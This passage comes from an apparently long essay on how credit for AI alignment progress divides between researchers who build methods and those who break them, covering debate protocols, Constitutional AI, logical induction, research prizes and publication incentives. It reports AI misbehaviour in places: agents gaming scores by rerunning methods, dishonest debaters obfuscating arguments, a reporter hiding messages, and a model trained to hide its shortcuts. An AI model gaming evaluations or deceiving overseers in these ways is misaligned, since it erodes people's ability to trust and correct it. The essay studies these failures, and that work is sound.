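Suppose a builder working alone would produce a method worth 40 on some scale, and a breaker working alone would produce nothing, because there would be nothing to break. Together they produce a method worth 100. If we credit each of them with what would be lost without them, the builder gets 100 and the breaker gets 60. These credits add up to 160, which is more than the method is worth.

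The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. If the builder arrives first, she adds 40 and the breaker adds 60. If the breaker arrives first, he adds nothing and she adds 100. On average, she gets 70 and he gets 30.

The prizewinner Davidad used this reasoning in a comment on ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He thought he would have been about half as likely to have his winning idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. If Davidad is counted first, each of them adds half of the idea's value, and if Viteri is counted first, Viteri adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, Viteri's share is a quarter. Davidad suggested passing 25 per cent of the prize to him, and believed the organisers did so.

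The estimate is only as reliable as the guess about what would have happened otherwise. If the builder would have found most of the flaws herself and reached 90 alone, the breaker's share falls from 30 to 5. If two breakers would each have found the same flaws, each gets 10. A breaker who could achieve nothing alone can get more than half only if the method would have done harm had nobody broken it. For example, if building alone is worth −20 because people would have relied on a useless defence, the breaker gets 60 of the 100.

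### What builders produced

Training from human feedback is among the most widely used constructive results in alignment. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second network, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices, usually from tens of thousands of comparisons. The first model is then trained to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form in 2017. The method removes the need to write down an objective, which is where the designers of the boat race went wrong, but it was not a fix for any one broken reward.

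Constitutional AI started from a known fault in an earlier Anthropic assistant, which often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests when rating the assistant. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harm with about ten written principles. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and the developers train a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness.

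Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. But their instructions told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the comparison partly measured evasiveness, the fault the method was meant to fix. The method also lets developers change what they are training for by editing a list, without collecting new labels. The people who noticed the evasiveness deserve some credit for the better answers, but hardly any for making the training goals easier to change.

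Agent foundations produced logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In formal logic, 1 + 1 = 2 implies every provable statement, so under ordinary probability theory anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π.

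Two earlier obstacles narrowed the search. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a method in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computer can even approximate it. The second obstacle was that probabilities obeying all the rules of logic give probability one to the output of any program that eventually stops. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) partly solved this problem by placing conditions on the unfinished approximations instead.

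Later that year, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated a probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Its criterion is that no trading strategy a computer can generate reasonably quickly may earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for every n. A trader could sell one share for each digit, pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, and gain 40 cents per share on average. The profits would grow without limit, so the price has to settle near 10 cents for digits that are too hard to predict.

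The researchers found an algorithm that meets this criterion and proved that it has many other properties earlier writers had wanted. For example, its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs over its current ones. The earlier failures had shown what a solution must avoid, but the market idea resembles much older arguments about betting. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the algorithm is inefficient and most of its guarantees apply only eventually. Other theorists do use it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), for example, builds on it and calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

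In August 2026 a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme automated some of the building. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattering the user. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and posted the result for the others to read. A separate program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unchanged scored zero.

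For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a hidden benchmark. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted 30 ideas, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But only the agents could refine their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck.

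The check for lost abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training.

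The agents could build only where somebody had already measured a failure because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they have nothing to improve without benchmarks. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the results did not generalise, so it also mattered that people had collected several kinds of counterexample for each failure.

### The debate sequence

In AI debate, breaking and building alternated for eight years. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. They hoped that a debater could lead the judge straight to the weak step in an opponent's long argument. In complexity theory terms, a judge with limited time who hears one argument can settle the problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge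 can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe to be much larger. In a first experiment, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played the debaters. They had found a series of problems and fixed most of them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the fix is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate.

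The scoring also rewarded overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 98 per cent chance of happening, and an honest debater says so while a dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the prize goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. The fix was a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that the rare loss outweighs the frequent small gains.

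Researchers studying debate in 2020 could not repair the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, without either side knowing where. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The judge can't reject all such arguments, because some honest ones are just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that those contain a hidden mistake. The theorem about PSPACE is still true, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and others had raised this difficulty years earlier, so they share credit for the break with the 2020 researchers, who found that people could construct such arguments for all the physics questions in the study.

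In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. This gave up the main advantage of debate, that most of the argument could stay unwritten. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) recovered some of that advantage. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

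Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The claim the prover picks will probably be true, and the estimate will then be off by only a tenth. If the prover hides the mistake again at the next level, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so the prover gains little by hiding mistakes.

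The drawback is that an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If only 50 of 99 are positive, one mistake is enough, and the prover is likely to lose even if the conclusion is true.

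An early version of the repair defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three researchers found the error, corrected the definition and became authors of the paper. Elizabeth Barnes, who had led the tests with human debaters, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She needed a way to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both.

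The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent can either show that an argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or pick one of its parts to examine. In the drug example, if the majority claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies the prover relies on don't support it, so a random pick finds a false claim at least one time in four. If an argument has three levels like this, one run reaches a mistake at least one time in 64, and 300 runs reach at least one mistake with about 99 per cent probability. With 99 studies at each level, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

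Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions and reveals nothing else. Researchers who want to extend debate to more problems therefore need to drop the black-box assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) returns to the original proposal and argues that theorists should ask what a model can learn through debate, as well as which answers a judge can certify.

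There is also some practical evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Developers have also used a similar method to train models for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

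The newest theorem depended on the 2018 proposal, the 2020 break and the invention of the later protocols. If all three were indispensable, the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. But Irving had already seen the difficulty in rough form, so someone would probably have pursued it eventually, and the 2020 break should get less than a third.

### Counting papers

Counting papers seems an easier way to compare the two kinds of work. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security according to their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences and journals. Among 15 other surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

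These figures depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review, about a type of attack, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another, about certificates, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang's figures for all 16 reviews, added up without removing duplicates, give 1.4 attack papers for every defence paper. Leaving out the attack review lowers this ratio to 1.1, and leaving out the certificates review instead raises it to 1.9.

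The figure of 2.15 is also misleading, because averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey had twice as many attacks as defences and another had half as many, their ratios would average 1.25, although the two surveys together could contain equal numbers of attacks and defences. Pooling the papers from the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or about 1.7 to 1.

Even an exact ratio of attacks to defences would not measure progress. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in one paper, but such a count would have recorded one attack and up to thirteen defences. Zhang leaves out benchmarks, which gave Anthropic's automated researchers their targets. Companies tend to keep their defences private, while outsiders publish attacks. Zhang also warns that the sample may not represent work on safety and alignment.

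*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on safety more broadly. It classified each by the risk it addresses and the kind of method it uses, so new attacks and new defences can both appear under "applied algorithms". A table of influential contributions lists the test that exposed guided backpropagation beside a method for interpreting networks. Someone would have to reclassify the papers to separate failure demonstrations from methods. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the work on agent foundations appears.

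Zhang's count appears to be the only one that separates breaking from building. Nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers on how to divide the credit between the two, or made a retrospective ranking that divides it.

### The four areas side by side

A comparison of what people broke, repaired and built doesn't need a common unit.

| Area | Broken | Repaired | Built without a prior break | In use |
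|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Evidential and causal theories, though the verdicts are disputed | Causal theory with deliberation; functional decision theory | Little since Newcomb's problem | By philosophers and theorists |
| Reward specification | Game scores, side-effect penalties, shutdown designs | Potential-based rewards; attainable utility preservation | Training from human feedback; quantilizers | Human and AI feedback, in training language models |
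| Interpretability | Some saliency maps, description scores and patching results | Mostly the tests, through baseline comparisons | Sparse autoencoders; activation patching | In research and trial audits |
| Adversarial evaluation | Most of the image defences tested in 2018 and 2020; KataGo; some answer keys | KataGo, in part; benchmarks with new questions | Little, since adversarial training and certificates both answer known attacks | Adaptive attacks, as a routine test of new defences |

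The most widely used method in reward specification owes little to any particular counterexample. Adversarial evaluation owes a great deal to counterexamples. Its main defences exist because researchers discovered that tiny changes to an input can fool a classifier, and developers would have trusted defences that did not work if researchers had not broken them. In decision theory, people have proposed many repairs, but philosophers don't agree that the original theories were broken.

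Logical induction is not in the table because it concerns beliefs rather than choices. It is probably the strongest evidence that agent foundations can build something. People who know the field well disagree about much of the rest. In 2023, for example, Nate Soares reviewed an early theorem by John Wentworth about which concepts different minds would share, part of the research that led to natural latents. Soares found a counterexample in which the same variable repeats, and Wentworth replied that the variables must all be different. The theorem therefore needed infinitely many variables, and another example showed that its result need not hold even approximately for a large finite number. Soares had hoped the theory would explain concepts such as "window", and objected that there are only finitely many windows.

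Soares thought Wentworth's technical results were oversold, but he liked the intuitions behind them and thought someone could plausibly repair the theorem. The later theorems on natural latents do not repair it, but they apply to as few as two observations and bound the errors. Soares also complained that hardly anyone reduced Wentworth's abstract claims to examples small enough to check. He had done this for a claim about markets, using an example with two traders, and Wentworth seemed to accept the objection once he understood it. In that part of the field, then, a shortage of people looking for counterexamples may have slowed the development of new theory.

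Thomas Kwa, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that more conceptual work was the best use of effort. He pointed out that theorists in the 1940s and 1950s had learned something about heredity by reasoning alone, but finding the structure of DNA took X-ray data. A reader with a background in neuroscience answered that Erwin Schrödinger had already argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an irregular crystal, which helped Watson and Crick know what to look for. The reader added that neuroscientists had collected data for a century and still understood little about the brain. Kwa accepted that theory can guide experiments early in a field's development, but said we don't know whether intelligence has a simple theory or is as messy as cancer.

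### What a number would require

The evidence supports some rough comparisons, but not a single percentage for the whole field. To calculate that percentage, we would need a common scale for results as different as logical induction and a broken image defence, and an estimate of what builders would have achieved without breakers. Breakers probably deserve more than half of the credit for what we know about image defences, because untested defences gave people false confidence. They deserve a much smaller share of the credit for training from human feedback.

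Automated researchers could make such estimates less speculative, because a team of agents can repeat the same project with one contributor missing. Chen and colleagues tested their own set-up this way, removing parts of it while working on flattery. Without the shared forum, the agents achieved 17.1 per cent of the possible improvement, down from 23.3 per cent. In another comparison, removing the survey of earlier research lowered the figure from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each condition in these two comparisons had only one run, so chance could explain some of the difference. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference over 30 runs.

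The same design could compare agents that receive a collection of known breaking cases with agents that don't. If both groups took the same hidden tests, the difference in their scores would replace the guess in the Shapley calculation. That would work for flattery or deception, but nobody has a benchmark for whether a theory of rational belief has improved.

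## Incentives to break and incentives to build

A theorist who spends three years on a theory of rational belief may have no way to show an employer that the theory has improved. A researcher who breaks an image classifier's defence can publish the altered pictures, and anyone can run them through the classifier to check the result. This difference in how easily people can demonstrate progress affects which projects they choose, regardless of how valuable the work is.

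Breaking a proposal is often quicker than building one because a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Schneier's firm broke its client's first cipher in a day. Subtle errors take longer to find, as Harwood and Gillen learned with the natural latents proof.

It is harder to predict who gets the credit. Zhang thinks attacks keep their prestige because people see them as discoveries about how AI systems work, while defences look like temporary fixes. A critique of one paper may get much less attention. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, with only 2 per cent as many citations as the original.

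### Three contests

The ELK contest paid builders. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that handled every counterexample listed so far, even if a new one would break it. A strategy new to ARC could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Whenever ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to handle it too. Entrants could also earn intermediate prizes for proposals that came with a new counterexample, but ARC's researchers judged the entries and did much of the breaking.

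ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The award depended on how much the breaker had to assume to defeat a proposal. Proposals that failed because a reporter could hide messages in its wording got an honourable mention, while those that failed only under a further pessimistic assumption got a prize.

The Alignment Research Center said that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It also acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. The contest was an expensive way to buy new ideas, but a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and the prize totals don't measure whether it did. Some entrants, such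 as Krakovna and Demski, were established researchers who might have worked on the problem anyway.

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture about natural latents. They said they might pay a fraction of that for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out anything like the conjecture. Whether to pay for a proof with a factor much larger than two or three would be a judgement call, so Lorell's 2026 proof, which had a factor of 1,771, might not have earned the money.

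The bounty offered nothing for checking a proof, so Harwood and Gillen could not have earned it by finding the flaw, even if the bounty had still been open. They spent 20 hours finding the flaw and days confirming it, so the full $500 would have come to less than $25 an hour. But the offer did draw their attention to the problem, and that may have been worth more to the sponsors than the proof they had asked for.

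The Inverse Scaling Prize paid breakers to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, contrary to the expectation that they do better. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a prize pool with up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, contributed a grant of $49,500.

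The organisers took precautions against false counterexamples. They tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't tailor a task to the quirks of one model series. They also had people check the answers, because larger models would almost certainly score worse on a true-or-false quiz with its answer key reversed.

One winning task added "not" to ordinary questions. When asked whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon, small models answered at random. Many larger ones associated beagles with dogs, ignored the "not" and wrongly chose "dog". The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in total. It awarded no second or grand prize, partly because many tasks did not demonstrate serious real-world consequences.

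Many of the trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell and then rose again as the model grew. On one task it rose throughout, and on four it still fell. When the prompt included one worked example, performance on those four either recovered at the largest size or stayed flat. GPT-4 also did well on at least four of the eleven tasks. But performance could still be poor after a reversal, and PaLM's best score on the questions with "not" was close to chance.

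The winning tasks remain counterexamples to the claim that a larger model in the same series always does better. They were much weaker evidence that still larger models would keep getting worse. Later researchers found similar failures in other settings. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduced tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found 375 cases of inverse scaling on benchmark subtasks for models that read both pictures and text. These fell into 171 combinations of model family and subtask, and in 87 per cent of those combinations accuracy both rose and fell as models grew.

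### What gets published

Zhang argues that reviewers judge attacks and defences by unequal standards. An attack needs to work only once, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions. People expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much less useful. Each new model also gives attackers a new target. An academic can demonstrate some hardware attacks with ordinary laboratory equipment, while defending against them may require the manufacturer to redesign the chip.

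These are plausible reasons for an excess of attack papers, but publication counts can't show that reviewers prefer them without figures on how many attack and defence papers each conference rejected. Attacks outnumbered defences at the security conferences in Zhang's sample, while the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had slightly more defences. Reviewers in the two fields may have different tastes, or the conferences may receive different submissions.

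There is also a case for publishing many attacks while a field is young, since defenders need to know what to defend against. Zhang accepts this for some areas but notes that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, as research on the best-known attacks matured. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, Carlini writes that basically any defence paper claiming strong results against every kind of attack is wrong, and that he would rather see researchers do something incremental well.

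Schaeffer and his co-authors have the opposite complaint, that machine learning has too little criticism. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its designers had tuned the standard one badly. He reported this on Twitter instead of writing a paper, because he thought the field would not value one. When critics do submit a paper, reviewers may not care about the work it criticises, or may have ties to the people who did it. Schaeffer and his colleagues propose a separate conference track for refutations, where the criticised researchers could respond. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal.

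Such a track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can be wrong too. In one case, critics reported that a defence against adversarial examples was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Criticism is sometimes rewarded, as when a 2021 paper that questioned several years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning won an award.

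Both complaints can be right because they concern different work. Someone who attacks a newly released model has a new exploit to publish. Showing that a colleague's comparison was unfair may take weeks and make an enemy, and the result is that the old method was just as good. Attacks on new models could therefore be oversupplied while checks of colleagues' comparisons are scarce.

There is better evidence that researchers leave failures unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93 per cent reported beating traditional methods, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak comparisons. In psychology, 96 per cent of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the outcome.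 Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), people who write up negative results lose time they could spend on other work and can expect few citations.

Conferences have begun to give negative results more recognition. NeurIPS (2026) added "Negative Results" to the contribution types that authors can select, with a high bar for significance and originality. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* made an existing reproducibility challenge an official track and described a careful but unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a result as a genuine contribution. But papers from that track appear in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, rather than in the NeurIPS proceedings, which may make them less attractive to someone building a career.

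### Training and funding

Training programmes teach people both to build and to break. Wentworth has run workshops on the builder and breaker game for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. In a similar workshop exercise, participants write down a plan that they think has a decent chance of avoiding disaster from advanced AI. They then take its weakest part, add detail until they find one or two flaws that break the plan, and try to repair it. The exercise discourages long lists of far-fetched objections, and participants are meant to drop a plan once it depends on dozens of things going right.

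Practising both roles may stop people from becoming attached to one of them, but that is a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing participants' later work with that of similar people who didn't take part.

Funders have asked for both kinds of work since 2025. In February of that year, Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants across 21 research areas, from jailbreaks and backdoors to new approaches to aligning superhuman AI. In July, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million whose topics ranged from complexity theory to adversarial testing. But these lists of topics don't show which applications won, and a funder may find it easier to choose a project that promises a working demonstration within a year.

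### Wentworth's charge and the replies

In December 2024, John Wentworth argued that such preferences had led most of the field astray. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compares alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on AI debate and produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Neither Bob nor the funders can easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely, but they can see that he is producing something. If this happened across a field, the field would fill with people working on easy problems, even if nobody intended that.

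Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A researcher who glimpses the hard part of a problem sees no way to begin, turns to something easier and then finds a reason why the easier work matters. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, and giving them a community largely separate from the existing field. He assumes that most researchers are avoiding the hard problems, linking to other essays for the argument, and does not measure how researchers choose their topics.

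A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attack on it. Experts in language once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, yet making the networks larger made them far more capable. Wentworth answered that most work in any field is poor, but in alignment the poor work is also what spreads. The commenter replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI research too, because many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on scaling. The two agreed that interpretability might be on the right track, but Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field seemed likely to have.

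Another commenter thought that Alice gave up too soon. No theorem shows that ELK or debate cannot work, and worst-case objections do not rule out a combination of imperfect methods that works on real networks. If researchers had treated those objections as final, they would never have run some useful experiments. Others pointed out that theorists who work without experiments can pursue elegant mathematics for years with no sign of whether it will help. And if good work is unintelligible to outsiders for years, a funder can't tell it from work that is going nowhere.

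Later reviewers of the essay were also divided. One wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS programme, and that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensibly choosing problems that people can solve. Another found the description of the field insightful but doubted that researchers must always work directly on the central problem.

Later events fit only half of Wentworth's example. ARC has mostly put its closest successor to the ELK problem on hold, much as Alice did. But work on debate has gone beyond toy results, producing theorems about when honest debaters can win and about the limits of such methods. No one yet knows whether debate will work on systems far more capable than people, so the theorems don't show that Bob chose the more important problem.

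### A laboratory's tests of its own models

A company has a financial interest in passing its own safety tests, because a failure could delay a product. It also has reasons to look for faults, since its customers may find any that it misses. Wentworth suggests that the interest in passing also affects which theories a company adopts. He imagines a chief executive who hears two safety experts and endorses the one whose views allow the company to keep racing. The reviewer who criticised the essay's account of MATS still agreed that laboratories have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

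Anthropic and DeepMind were open enough to let the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize test private models, many of which did badly on the winning tasks. But for GPT-4, McKenzie and his co-authors received results on only five tasks, through private correspondence, and had no further details about the model, so readers can't tell whether it would have done worse on the others.

The Google researchers who reported that many trends reversed were testing their own company's model. They used modified prompts in the first version of their paper, then switched to the contest's exact prompts in the second, which also incorporated feedback from one of the organisers. Wei and colleagues also reported the tasks on which PaLM still did badly. Google later disclosed that it had accidentally trained a model to hide its shortcuts, another case of a company publishing something unflattering about its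 own work.

These cases don't show how often companies withhold bad results. Selective reporting could mislead even if every published number were accurate. Suppose a faulty model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one version of a test. A laboratory that tries five independent versions has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to report. Publishing the list of tests before running them, as Vaid did with the experiments on cheating agents, makes selective reporting harder to hide. Letting outsiders choose and run the tests would make it harder still, provided the company doesn't control which results they can publish.

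### When search and proof become cheap

In 2025 one reader gave the natural latents bounty problem to Google's Gemini model, which could not prove it. By August 2026, language models had written the proof that Lorell published. A bounty for a result that Lean can check can now attract many machine-generated entries. Extra entries add little work for the sponsor because Lean rejects nearly all bad proofs, although someone still has to check the formal statement.

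A contest like ARC's would be much harder to run if AI models helped entrants submit many more proposals. If an expert needs an hour to judge each one, 197 proposals take about five working weeks, and 10,000 would take about five years. Journals and conferences have a similar problem. Schaeffer's group reports that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, up about tenfold in less than a decade. NeurIPS (2026) explained in June that it required position papers to be substantially human-written because AI-written papers pose an acute risk to peer review.

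Unpublished failures may also matter more when AI systems choose experiments. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when others test them. In its example, the shares are 92 and 36 per cent, a gap of 56 percentage points. An AI system that learned from such a literature would be far too optimistic about new ideas and might repeat unrecorded failures. A well-documented failure could save thousands of agents from trying the same thing, which would give funders a better reason to pay for the documentation.

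It is less clear how easier search will affect which problems researchers choose. Agents make the fastest progress where a program can score the result, so they may draw even more money towards work that is easy to check. They could also finish much of that work and leave people more time for the rest. Either outcome is plausible, and most of the evidence so far comes from problems that somebody had already made precise.

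Many problems in AI security are not precisely defined. *Position* (2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older attacks on image classifiers. An automated search might find a thousand prompts that produce disturbing answers, but they don't refute a defence until someone specifies which answers it was supposed to prevent. In 2020 Carlini made the same complaint about InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. Its designers called it private without defining privacy, so he saw no way to write a paper claiming to break it.
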